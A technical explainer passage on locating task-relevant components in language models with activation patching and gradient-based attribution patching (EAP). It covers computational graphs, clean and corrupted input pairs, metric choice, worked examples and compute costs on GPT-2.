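# Locating task-relevant features in neural networks with attribution scores

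## Background: computational graphs, task features and circuits

A language model predicts the next word of a text by passing vectors through many layers of arithmetic. Researchers can inspect every number in these layers, but the numbers aren't labelled with what they represent. For example, when a model continues "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is", the plural form of "keys" has affected the computation somewhere, but the model's parameters don't directly show where. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the internals of trained networks to answer such questions. One of its tools is the attribution score, which uses gradients to estimate how much one internal component contributes to one behaviour. A single calculation can produce scores for every component at once.

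Attribution scores estimate the result of an experiment that researchers could also run directly, but much more slowly. The experiment requires a representation of the network as a graph and a task simple enough to have a clear right answer.

### The network as a graph

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has been the usual test model for this work. It has 117 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, but it is a transformer, like most later language models. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding table maps each token to a vector. The vectors then pass through 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions. For example, in "the keys to the cabinet", a head at "cabinet" can bring in information that earlier layers computed at "keys".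 The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. Finally, an unembedding matrix turns the last position's vector into logits, one raw score per vocabulary token, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities.

Heads and MLPs do not simply hand their output to the next layer. Each adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and each takes its input from that total as it stands at that point. The stream does no processing of its own, which is why Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat it as a communication channel between layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write its content after layer $\ell$ as

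$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and $\text{Attn}_k$ is the summed output of all the heads in layer $k$. The formula omits layer normalisation, a rescaling of each component's input, most of which can be folded into the neighbouring weights.

Because the residual stream is a sum, one can ask how the input to an MLP in layer 9 would change if a single term, such as the output of a head in layer 4, took another value. This makes it possible to draw the model as a computational graph. The nodes are the heads and MLPs, with the embedding as the starting point and the logits as the end. A directed edge from $u$ to $v$ means that $u$'s output is one of the terms in $v$'s input. Since the sum keeps every term, each node has an edge to every later node that reads from the stream, even one many layers further on. Conmy, Mavor-Parker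 and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that the running program never handles these long edges separately. The graph still describes the computation correctly, as do other graphs of the same model, such as one with single neurons as nodes or one with a separate node for each token position.

In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) report that GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. This total is the sum of the edges into the attention heads, the MLPs and the logits. Each head reads from the residual stream through three inputs, one each for its queries, keys and values. The queries and keys determine which positions the head attends to, and the values determine what it carries over. Each input has an edge from the embedding and from every head and MLP in earlier layers, which makes 31,320 edges into heads.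 An MLP has a single input, with edges from those same sources and from the heads in its own layer, so the 12 MLPs add 1,014 edges. The logits receive the remaining 157, one each from the embedding, the 144 heads and the 12 MLPs.

### A task feature, two inputs and a metric

The running example is subject-verb agreement. The clean input is "The keys on the cabinet" and the corrupted input is "The key on the cabinet". The task feature is the information that differs between the two inputs and changes the correct next word. Here, it is the grammatical number of the subject. "Cabinet" is singular in both inputs, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would get the clean input wrong. A task feature is a property of the inputs, whereas a sparse feature is a direction in activation space that a separately trained network, such as a sparse autoencoder, has learned from the model's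 activations.

To measure the behaviour, researchers reduce the model's output to a single number, the metric. For this pair it is

$$M(x) = p(\text{are} \mid x) - p(\text{is} \mid x)$$

which should be positive on the clean input and negative on the corrupted one. Hanna and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 2,000 pairs of this type with a slightly broader version of the metric, the probability of all verbs that agree with the clean subject minus the probability of those that do not. The average was 0.16 on clean inputs and −0.16 on corrupted ones. Changing the number of the subject therefore moves the metric by 0.32, and the search is for the components through which that change passes.

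Two other tasks recur in the literature. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and the metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". In Greater-Than, it must complete "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a two-digit number above 41, and the metric is the probability of valid endings minus that of invalid ones.

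### Activation patching

Running the model on both inputs shows that number affects the output. It does not show where. For that, researchers use activation patching. They run the model on the corrupted input and store its activations. Then they run it on the clean input, but at one chosen component they overwrite the activation with the stored value, let everything downstream compute from the altered value, and read off the metric. For an edge $E$ with corrupted activation $e_{\text{corr}}$ the effect is

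$$\Delta_E = M\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(E = e_{\text{corr}})\big) - M(x_{\text{clean}})$$

The "do" comes from the theory of causal inference and marks a value that the experimenter sets, rather than one that arises by itself. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, use the same expression but take its absolute value, which discards the direction of the effect. For example, if patching a head lowered the agreement metric from 0.16 to 0.10, the effect would be −0.06, and the negative sign would show that the head's clean activation supported "are". Other work, including the survey by Barez and colleagues, subtracts in the opposite order, which flips every sign.

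Patching a node changes the input to every node that reads from it, whereas patching an edge sends the corrupted term only to the node at the end of that edge, and the other nodes still receive the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that activation patching is also called interchange intervention and causal tracing, among other names.

The result of patching depends heavily on the replacement value. Setting a head's output to zero would remove everything the head contributes, including what is unrelated to number. It may also push the network into a state that no real input produces, which Lawrence Chan and others gave in 2022 as a reason to take the value from a second input instead. Conmy and colleagues also use a second input, giving as their reason that more interpretability projects had done so. With a matched pair of inputs,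 patching leaves unchanged whatever the two runs have in common. In GPT-2 the vectors at a position depend only on that token and the ones before it, so at the opening "The" they are identical in both runs and patching has no effect. A component that signals that a verb is due next may be indispensable for producing "are", but patching cannot detect it if its activation is the same on both inputs.

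### Circuits and the search for them

A circuit is a subgraph that runs from the input to the output and reproduces the model's behaviour on a task when everything outside it is ablated. To ablate an activation is to replace it with a value that lacks the task information, most often its corrupted value. Hanna and colleagues spell the test out. The model runs on the clean input, and each node $v$ receives

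$$\sum_{u \to v} \big( i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u \big)$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 if not, $z_u$ is the output of $u$ in the current run, and $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted input. With every edge in the circuit this is the ordinary clean run, and with none it is equivalent to the corrupted run. A good agreement circuit would keep the metric near 0.16 with only a small fraction of the edges; faithfulness is the measure of how much it keeps. Researchers would like the smallest subgraph that passes, but GPT-2 small has 2 to the power of 32,491 subsets of edges, and nobody can check them all.

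Causal mediation analysis, a method from causal inference, was an early form of activation patching. It separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, from the part that does not. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treated a neuron or an attention head as the mediator. They kept "The nurse said that" as the input, set one component to the value it would have had with "man" in place of "nurse", and measured how far the model's prediction shifted from "she" towards "he". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced a whole circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) by hand, working backwards from the logits to 26 attention heads in seven classes. In 2023 Conmy and colleagues automated the search with the ACDC algorithm. Later that year Syed and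 colleagues built a circuit search on gradient estimates of patching effects, which already existed when ACDC appeared.

ACDC starts with the full graph and works from the logits back towards the input. At each node, it tests the incoming edges one by one. It replaces an edge's value with the corrupted value and uses the KL divergence to measure how far the model's output distribution has moved from the original. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold $\tau$, ACDC removes the edge permanently; otherwise it restores the edge. Each test runs on the graph left by earlier removals.

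On Greater-Than, the procedure kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, all of which researchers had already found by hand. It was less dependable elsewhere. Conmy and colleagues report that the results depend heavily on the threshold and the metric, and in one case on the order in which the algorithm visited the edges. Atkinson and Prakash (2024), in *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, consider the algorithm a less lasting contribution than the demonstration that a program can search for circuits and that researchers can grade it against known ones.

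Compute limits how far patching can go, because every patch requires its own forward pass, a complete run of the model. Patching all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small on 1,000 input pairs takes about 32 million runs. Syed and colleagues left exhaustive patching out of their GPT-2 small comparisons for this reason. Hanna and colleagues included it for GPT-2 small but dropped it for GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, which have 1.5 and 2.8 billion parameters. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. Syed and colleagues call the growth exponential, but ACDC tests each edge only once. GPT-2 XL, with 48 layers of 25 heads each, has 2,235,025 edges by the same count that gives 32,491 for GPT-2 small. That is 69 times as many edges, and each run also takes more compute because the model has 13 times as many parameters.

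Restricting the search to nodes reduces the compute needed, which then grows only in proportion to the number of nodes. According to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) in *AtP*, even this can take too much compute for the largest models. This has led to interest in attribution patching, a linear estimate that Nanda introduced in *Attribution Patching*. It replaces the separate runs with two forward passes and one backward pass per input pair.

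### Locations and circuits

Patching one component at a time yields locations, which are nodes or edges, sometimes at a single token position, whose activations carry the task feature in a way that affects the output. In the agreement example, the model makes its prediction from the vector at "cabinet", and only attention heads can move information between positions, so at least one head must bring the number of the subject from "keys" to "cabinet", directly or through a position in between. That head is a location, and there are probably others, such as an early component that processes "keys" and a late one that raises the logit of "are". None of these locations is a circuit, because a circuit must contain an unbroken route from the input to the logits and be sufficient by itself.

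The two notions also rely on different experiments. One tests a location by corrupting a single activation in an otherwise clean network, and a circuit by corrupting everything except a few edges. If the effects of components added up, this difference would hardly matter, and one could assemble a circuit from the strongest locations.

The separate effects of a model's components sometimes nearly add up to their combined effect. When Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in how GPT-2 models resolve pronouns, the effects of individual attention heads summed to within about 11 per cent of the effect of intervening on all heads together. In GPT-2 small, intervening on ten of the 144 heads was enough to match the effect of intervening on all of them.

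In the harder case of IOI, Wang and colleagues found a circuit with heads that detect the repeated name, heads that steer attention away from it, and "name mover" heads that copy the remaining name to the output. The circuit also has backup name movers, which do little in the intact model but take over the copying when the regular ones are ablated. Patching the backups one at a time makes them look unimportant, and patching a regular name mover can understate its role because the backups partly compensate. Wang and colleagues also found heads that write against the correct name. These heads have large effects, but removing them raises the metric. Whether they belong in the circuit depends on whether one wants a subgraph that performs the task well or one that behaves as the model does.

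*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, scores the two problems on separate tracks. On one track, a method must find the subgraph that performs a task. On the other, it must find where, and in what form, the network holds a particular variable, such as the number of the subject in the running example. Attribution scores estimate the effect of changing one component at a time, but researchers use them both to assemble circuits and to say where a model represents a feature. The rest of the method must establish how these locations relate to circuits and how far the scores can support either use.

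## Building the input pairs and choosing the metric

Before calculating attribution scores, researchers choose a corrupted input for each clean one and a metric, a number computed from the model's output. These choices determine which task feature the scores refer to. Mueller and colleagues say that the corrupted input and the metric each largely define the task. Two researchers who start from the same clean sentence can identify quite different components if they pair it with different corrupted inputs.

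### What a pair isolates

The answer to the IOI sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". There are several ways to corrupt the sentence by changing only names.

| Names in the corrupted input | Correct answer | What differs from the clean input |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | John | The answer, and its place in the first clause |
| John and Mary … Mary | John | The answer, but not its place |
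| John and Mary … John | Mary | The place of the answer only |
| Mary and John … Sally | None | Whether any name occurs twice |

In the first row, "Mary" replaces the second "John", so the two names swap roles. The corrupted sentence is a valid IOI problem with the opposite answer, and the metric goes from positive to negative. Because both inputs contain a repeated name, a head that detected only the repetition would have the same activation in both runs and would score zero. If a head's output specifies which name is repeated, or where it first occurred, that output would differ between the runs and the head could have a nonzero score.

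With the third name, "Sally", no name occurs twice. Hanna and colleagues, who use this corruption, note that it leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely, so the metric drops to around zero instead of changing sign. The activation of the head that detects repetition now differs between the runs. Because the metric changes only about half as much, scores from the two kinds of pair are not on the same scale.

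Mueller and colleagues use both designs in their benchmark. They use the third-name version to find circuits. To find where a model stores a particular variable, they change the order of the names, their roles, or both, which lets them separate the answer's identity from its position.

The choice of input pairs affects the results. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) patched the attention heads of GPT-2 small on 500 role-swapped prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect lay more than two standard deviations from the mean. They found one of the three name movers and neither of the two heads known to detect the repeated name. When they instead put random names in the first clause and left the second unchanged, they found all three name movers in the same model with almost every variant of patching they tried.

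### Why some necessary components score zero

The attribution score of an activation $a$ is

$$(a_{\text{corr}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \nabla_a M$$

If a component's activation is the same in both runs, the first factor is zero, so the score is zero whatever the gradient. Exact patching cannot detect the component either, so the zero score isn't an error in the linear estimate.

This can hide a large effect, as an invented example of subject-verb agreement shows. Suppose one component detects that a verb is due and adds 3 to the logits of both "are" and "is". The rest of the network adds 1 to "are" and subtracts 1 from "is" when the subject is "keys", and does the reverse when it is "key". If the exponentials of all other logits sum to 60, the probability of "are" minus that of "is" is about 0.39 on the clean input, where the subject is "keys". Setting the first component's output to zero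 would reduce this difference to 0.04, because the model would rarely produce either verb. Yet the component's attribution score is exactly zero, because a verb is due in both sentences and the component's output is therefore the same.

In a real model, a component's activations on the two inputs would rarely match exactly after the position where the inputs diverge, because later components read from a residual stream that already contains the difference. Such a component would get a small score that is weak evidence of how much the computation depends on it.

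Heimersheim and Nanda give a similar case. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that process the person's identity. It misses components that represent the sentence being about a political leader or the answer being a country, because patching locates only the parts of the mechanism that differ between the two runs. Finding the component that represents that a verb is due would take another pair, perhaps "The keys on the cabinet" and "The keys on the wooden", with a metric that compares verbs with nouns. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow differences for exploring a model, and a broad set of inputs that varies everything the circuit supposedly computes for verifying a finished circuit.

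### Requirements on a pair

*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) states the usual requirement that the two inputs should differ only in the task-relevant feature and match in surface form, length and tokenization. Each of these conditions prevents a particular error.

The clean and corrupted inputs need the same number of tokens because the method subtracts activations position by position. If the corrupted subject took two tokens and the clean one took one, every later word in the corrupted input would be one position further along. The subtraction would compare "on" with the second token of a noun, and the last position of the longer input would have no counterpart. Mueller and colleagues therefore checked that every name in their IOI data is a single token in every model they tested.

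Inputs of equal length can still be misaligned. "The keys on the cabinet" and "On the cabinet the key" both have five words, but the activations differ at every position because of word order, and the difference in number is mixed in with that. "The keys on the cabinet" and "The child on the cabinet" do line up, but they differ in animacy as well as number. A head that carries the meaning of the noun could then get a score that has nothing to do with agreement.

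The model should also be able to answer both inputs correctly. In one of Mueller and colleagues' multiple-choice tasks, the corrupted version replaces the answer labels A to D with random letters. Qwen-2.5 0.5B answers all of the original questions correctly but only 52 per cent of the relabelled ones. Where it fails, the corrupted run does not represent a clear alternative answer, so the difference between the runs is hard to interpret.

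Some earlier studies added random noise to the embeddings of the key tokens instead of searching for a matching word. Zhang and Nanda found signs that this noise disrupts the model beyond removing the information. On clean IOI prompts, the name movers place 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Swapping the names preserves this pattern with the roles reversed, but adding noise splits the attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. When Zhang and Nanda restored the clean values of the heads that steer the name movers, they recovered the whole logit difference after a swap but only about half of it after noise. They recommend noise only where no suitable replacement token exists.

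### Which run to patch

So far, patching has meant putting a corrupted value into a clean run, which tests whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour. The reverse, putting a clean value into a corrupted run, tests whether the component is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda call the two directions noising and denoising, and stress that they can give different results.

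Suppose components A and B are both on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run, and a third component, C, combines them and passes the result to the output.

| | Corrupt A in the clean run | Restore A in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs A and B | Behaviour breaks | No effect |
| C needs A or B | No effect | Behaviour returns |

In the AND case, restoring A alone has no effect because B is still off. In the OR case, corrupting A alone has no effect because B is still on. Gradients follow the same pattern. If 1 stands for on and 0 for off, AND is the product $AB$, whose derivative with respect to $A$ is $B$, and OR is $A + B - AB$, whose derivative is $1 - B$. At the clean run, where $B = 1$, these derivatives are 1 and 0, so attribution with a clean-run gradient detects the inputs of an AND and misses those of an OR. With a gradient taken at the corrupted run, where $B = 0$,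 attribution detects the inputs of an OR and misses those of an AND.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the AND case with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the two words together. Corrupting either the head or the neuron breaks the completion. Restoring the head alone does not repair it, but restoring the neuron does, because the neuron's stored value was computed from clean inputs. Restoring a component can therefore recover the behaviour even when the circuit also needs earlier components.

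The backup name movers in IOI resemble an imperfect OR. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backups made up for about 70 per cent of a lost component's effect. The remaining 30 per cent is often enough for patching to detect the original component.

### Choosing the metric

For a task with one right and one wrong answer, the usual metric is the logit difference. It equals the difference between the log probabilities of the two answers, because the normalising term of the softmax cancels. A component that raises the logits of both answers equally leaves the difference unchanged. Apart from layer normalisation, the metric is a linear function of the final residual stream, which suits a linear estimate. Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most when metrics disagree, but they warn that it can give false positives. The corrupted run tends to favour the wrong answer strongly, so a patch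 that merely damages the model can lower that answer's logit and look like a partial recovery.

The Greater-Than and agreement tasks have several right answers, so their metric is a difference between summed probabilities. The drawback is that the same change in a logit can change a probability by very different amounts. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

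Probabilities also cannot fall below zero, which can hide components that lower the right answer's logit. Zhang and Nanda restored clean activations in corrupted IOI runs, where the clean answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. One of the two heads known to lower the correct name's logit had an effect of −0.022, just short of their detection threshold of −0.027. They detected both heads when they used the logit difference as the metric. The floor matters less when corrupted values are patched into clean runs, because the answer starts with a higher probability.

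KL divergence compares the whole output distribution with that of the clean run, so it works for any task and needs no list of right and wrong answers. It also penalises change in either direction, whereas a circuit can match or exceed the full model's logit difference simply by leaving out components that lower it. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, Conmy and colleagues proposed KL divergence to address this problem, but it also registers many changes unrelated to the task. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out that it does not show whether a component pushes the model towards the right answer or away from it.

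With exact patching, researchers can compute every metric from the same output, so adding metrics takes almost no extra compute. Attribution requires a separate backward pass for each metric.

### Why KL divergence fails with plain attribution

KL divergence has a further problem that affects only gradient-based scores. Let $p$ be the output distribution of the clean run, $q$ that of the current run, and $s_j$ the current logit of token $j$. Then

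$$D = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}, \qquad \frac{\partial D}{\partial s_j} = q_j - p_j$$

Plain attribution takes its gradient at the clean run, where $q$ equals $p$, so the derivative is zero for every token. By the chain rule, the gradient is then zero for every activation in the network, which makes every score zero. Syed and colleagues explain that the divergence is never negative and equals zero in the unpatched run, so that run is a global minimum, where the gradient is zero.

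Exact patching doesn't have this problem, because it measures the divergence after a change of finite size. Suppose the model gives "are" a probability of 0.8 and "is" 0.2, and a patch reduces the gap between their logits by 1. The divergence rises from 0 to about 0.095, but the patch's attribution score is 0. Syed and colleagues avoided the problem by using task-specific metrics. Hanna and colleagues can use KL divergence because they also take gradients at blends of the two inputs, where $q$ differs from $p$.

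### Inputs that do not fit a template

IOI and agreement sentences come from templates, so matched pairs are easy to generate. For other kinds of input, researchers must decide what to hold fixed.

Graph neural networks take a graph as input, such as a road map with distances, and repeatedly update a vector at each node from those of its neighbours. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) keeps the nodes and edges of the input graph and corrupts only the numbers attached to them, so every activation in the clean run has a counterpart in the corrupted run. The paper tests this on a network trained to find shortest distances by the Bellman-Ford algorithm. Clean inputs mark the source node with 0 and all other nodes with 1,000. Corrupted inputs swap these values and set every distance to zero. Each neuron has one activation per node of the input graph, so the paper averages its scores over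 the nodes.

They recovered the 10-parameter circuit that theory predicts from a computational graph with 18,240 edges. This is weak evidence for the design of the pairs, because ranking connections by weight size, which uses no pairs, recovered the same circuit. Training had rewarded the network for having few non-zero weights.

Masked diffusion models generate text by starting with mask tokens and filling them in over several steps, using context on both sides. Because masks are part of the model's normal input, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) do not use them as the corruption in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*. They keep the masks, the target positions and the schedule of filling-in steps the same in both runs, and change only the visible words that determine the answer. They also use only examples that both the diffusion model and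 the ordinary language model it came from get right. In Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, that leaves about 20 per cent of the examples, so the scores come only from successes on what are probably the easier cases.

Open-ended answers are harder still, because there may be no correct alternative for building a corrupted input. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) proposes clean-to-clean patching. The model first produces a response. Sun then pads the original input to the length of that response and runs the model on it. This run is the baseline, in which the model has written nothing, and Sun patches its activations into a run on the response. The metric is the sum of the KL divergences at each token of the response, with the preceding tokens held fixed.

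Comparing a written response with padding makes attribution possible when no contrasting input is available, but the two inputs then differ in more than one property. All of their differences, including grammar and topic, contribute to the scores. A long run of padding may also be as unlike the model's training data as noise is.

### Scores without corrupted inputs

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues calculate scores without a corrupted input. Their method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, assumes that paraphrases of a prompt should use the same computation. They take 100 prompts per task, each in five paraphrases, and calculate the gradient of the task loss with respect to the model's weights. Attribution patching instead uses the gradient with respect to activations. Averaging over the five paraphrases reduces the influence of wording and gives one gradient $g_i$ per prompt.

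They then treat the attention heads of each layer as one block and the layer's MLP matrices as another. Within each block, a singular value decomposition finds the directions along which the gradients of the 100 prompts mainly lie. The method keeps enough of these directions to cover 95 per cent of the total squared length of the gradients. The score of a unit $u$, which is one head or one MLP matrix, is

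$$I(u) = \left\lVert \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{g_i}{\lVert g_i \rVert} \right\rVert \cdot \frac{\lVert U_u \rVert^2}{d_u}$$

where $g_i$ includes only the weights of the block, $U_u$ is the part of the retained directions that falls on the unit's own weights, and $d_u$ is the number of those weights. The first factor is close to 1 if the gradients of different prompts point the same way and close to 0 if they scatter. The second is the unit's share of the common directions, adjusted for its size.

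The authors tested the method on twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, patching the top-ranked heads together and measuring how quickly the metric moved. The rankings were about as good as those of EAP and EAP-IG, and sometimes better. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the top ten heads were all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified by hand, matching EAP-IG's result. Ranking heads by the size of the same gradients did little better than chance, so the decomposition appears to account for the method's success.

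Because the score involves no subtraction, a component that behaves the same way on two inputs does not drop out. Nine heads, all in the first three layers, contributed to all twelve tasks. The effects of shared heads like these can easily cancel in a matched pair.

In exchange, the method gives up the direct link to an experiment. Whereas an attribution score predicts the effect of replacing a particular activation, a weight gradient measures how the loss would respond to changes in the weights, and it can be large for a head that currently contributes little to the answer. The scores are also never negative, so they do not distinguish heads that support the right answer from heads that oppose it. They rank whole units without regard to edges or token positions, and they are not specific to one task feature, because the procedure does not separate number from everything else the prompts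 have in common.

The method still uses some contrasts. Its loss is a logit or probability difference between right and wrong answers, and the authors needed clean and corrupted pairs to evaluate the rankings. Paraphrases also create design problems. In a task about the colours of objects, gradients differed about 80 per cent as much between paraphrases of one prompt as between different prompts, compared with 13 per cent in one version of the agreement task. The authors describe the directions they find as "interpretive lenses rather than guaranteed mediators" and suggest using them to choose targets for patching with matched pairs.

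## Scoring every node and edge with one backward pass

Attribution patching estimates the result of activation patching from the slope of the metric at the clean activation. Backpropagation, the procedure used to compute gradients during training, computes the slopes for all activations at once, so the number of runs hardly depends on the number of components.

### From a patch to a slope

Take one activation $a$ and keep the input fixed. Everything the network computes after $a$ depends on it, so the metric is a function $M(a)$. A patch moves the activation from $a_{\text{clean}}$ to $a_{\text{corr}}$, a step of $\delta = a_{\text{corr}} - a_{\text{clean}}$. If the function is smooth, Taylor's theorem gives

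$$M(a_{\text{clean}} + \delta) = M(a_{\text{clean}}) + \delta \cdot \nabla_a M(a_{\text{clean}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \dots$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope itself changes. Attribution patching keeps the first two terms and drops the rest. Subtracting $M(a_{\text{clean}})$ from both sides leaves

$$\Delta \approx (a_{\text{corr}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \nabla_a M(a_{\text{clean}})$$

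The left side is the exact patching effect, and the right side is the attribution score. Each entry of the gradient is the rate at which the metric rises as the corresponding coordinate of the activation increases. The dot product multiplies each coordinate's change by its gradient entry and sums the results.

The score would equal the exact effect if the metric were a linear function of the activation. In a real network the two usually differ, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the difference to the quadratic term. The gradient depends only on the clean run, so testing a second corrupted version of the same sentence takes one more forward pass.

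### Node scores and edge scores

For a node $u$ with clean output $z_u$ and corrupted output $z'_u$, the score is

$$s(u) = (z'_u - z_u) \cdot \nabla_{z_u} M$$

For an edge, the patch reaches only one reader. If $x_v$ is the summed input of node $v$, patching the edge from $u$ to $v$ moves $x_v$ by $z'_u - z_u$. The score is therefore

$$s(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u) \cdot \nabla_{x_v} M$$

The difference comes from the node that writes and the gradient from the node that reads.

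The two forms are connected by the chain rule. A small change in $z_u$ enters the input of every reader unaltered, so the gradient at $u$'s output is the sum of the gradients at its readers' inputs:

$$\nabla_{z_u} M = \sum_{v:\,u \to v} \nabla_{x_v} M \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad s(u) = \sum_{v:\,u \to v} s(u \to v)$$

A node's score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing edges. The exact effects of patching may not add up this way, because two patched edges can interact downstream.

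Nanda points out that the scores of all edges into $v$ similarly add up to the score for replacing $v$'s entire input. This sum generally differs from $v$'s node score, which uses the actual change in $v$'s output. If $v$ is an MLP, its output is a non-linear function of its input, so it can change by more or less than the slope at the clean input predicts.

### A worked example

Suppose node $u$ outputs $(1, 3)$ on the clean input and $(0.5, 1)$ on the corrupted one. The difference is $(-0.5, -2)$. Two nodes, $v$ and $w$, read the output.

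| Edge | Gradient at the reader's input | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u \to v$ | $(0.4, 0.7)$ | $-0.5 \times 0.4 - 2 \times 0.7$ | $-1.6$ |
| $u \to w$ | $(1, -0.25)$ | $-0.5 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.25$ | $0$ |

Patching the edge from $u$ to $v$ is estimated to lower the metric by 1.6, and patching the edge from $u$ to $w$ is estimated to leave it unchanged, even though the change in $u$ is the same in both cases.

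The edge scores zero because two effects cancel, not because $w$ is insensitive to $u$. Both entries of the gradient at $w$ are non-zero, but the drop in the first coordinate lowers the metric by 0.5 and the drop in the second raises it by 0.5. If only the first coordinate changed, giving a corrupted output of $(0.5, 3)$, the same edge would score −0.5.

If $v$ and $w$ are the only readers, the gradient at $u$'s output is $(1.4, 0.45)$, and the node score is $-0.7 - 0.9 = -1.6$, which equals the sum of the two edge scores. If the gradient at $w$ were instead $(-0.4, -0.7)$, the edge to $w$ would score $+1.6$ and the node would score zero, even though both of its edges matter. Scoring edges separately reveals this cancellation.

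### The algorithm

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the edge formula to the whole computational graph:

1. Run the model on the corrupted input and store the output of every node.
2. Run it on the clean input, store the same outputs, and compute the metric.
3. Run a backward pass from the metric and store the gradient at the input of every node.
4. For each edge, subtract the writer's clean output from its corrupted output and take the dot product with the reader's gradient. If the graph has no separate nodes for token positions, add up the results over positions.
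5. Repeat this for every input pair and take the mean score of each edge.
6. Sort the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keep the top $k$ as the circuit.

Steps 1 to 5 with the node formula give attribution patching for nodes.

A single backward pass is enough because it computes the metric's gradient at every node. It starts at the metric and works back through the network. For each node, it adds the gradients from the nodes that use that node's output, then multiplies the sum by the derivative of the node's own function. This gives the gradient at the node's input, which the pass needs to continue to earlier layers. Training discards these intermediate gradients after using them to update the weights, but attribution patching keeps them.

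All edges into $v$ share one gradient. This is because $x_v$ is a sum, and the derivative of the metric is the same with respect to each term in the sum, as Syed and colleagues show in an appendix. GPT-2 small has 445 inputs that read from the residual stream (three for each of the 144 heads, one for each of the 12 MLPs, and the logits) and 157 nodes that write to it. At each token position, 445 gradients and 157 differences are enough to score all 32,491 edges. Nanda suggests computing the dot products of these gradients and differences as a single matrix multiplication.

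Ordinary code stores the residual stream as one shared vector, so the gradient at any point in the stream mixes the contributions of all later components that read from it. To separate these contributions, Nanda imagines that each component receives its own copy of the stream and takes the gradient with respect to that copy.

### The number of passes

Exact patching and ACDC both need a forward pass on every input pair for each edge they test, plus the clean and corrupted runs. The table uses the edge counts of GPT-2 small (32,491) and GPT-2 XL (2,235,025).

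| Method | Passes per input pair | GPT-2 small, 1,000 pairs | GPT-2 XL, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of every edge | One per edge, plus 2 | 32.5 million | 2.2 billion |
| ACDC at one threshold | Up to one per edge, plus 2 | Up to 32.5 million | Up to 2.2 billion |
| EAP | 2 forward, 1 backward | 3,000 | 3,000 |

A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, by Nanda's estimate, so EAP uses the equivalent of four forward passes per pair. On GPT-2 small, exact patching takes about 8,000 times as much computation. ACDC must also run its tests in sequence, because each depends on which edges the earlier ones removed, and finding a circuit of a different size requires a new search with another threshold. Exact patching and EAP instead rank the edges, so researchers can select circuits of any size from the same ranking.

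The gap widens as the graph grows. CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model, has 3.88 million edges, which Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues consider too many for ACDC to be practical in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024). If every neuron at every token position is a node, Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model, has 2.7 billion nodes on a 1,024-token prompt, according to Kramár and colleagues. Exact patching would need one forward pass per node for a single pair of inputs.

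EAP requires computation beyond its three passes, because it also takes a dot product for each edge. In GPT-2 small, the 32,491 products of 768-dimensional vectors take about 25 million multiplications per token, roughly a fifth of a forward pass. In GPT-2 XL, where the vectors have 1,600 dimensions, the products take about 3.6 billion multiplications per token, more than two forward passes. That is still negligible compared with two million separate runs, but the computation grows with the number of edges. The products for nodes take little computation at any model size.

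### Origins of the method

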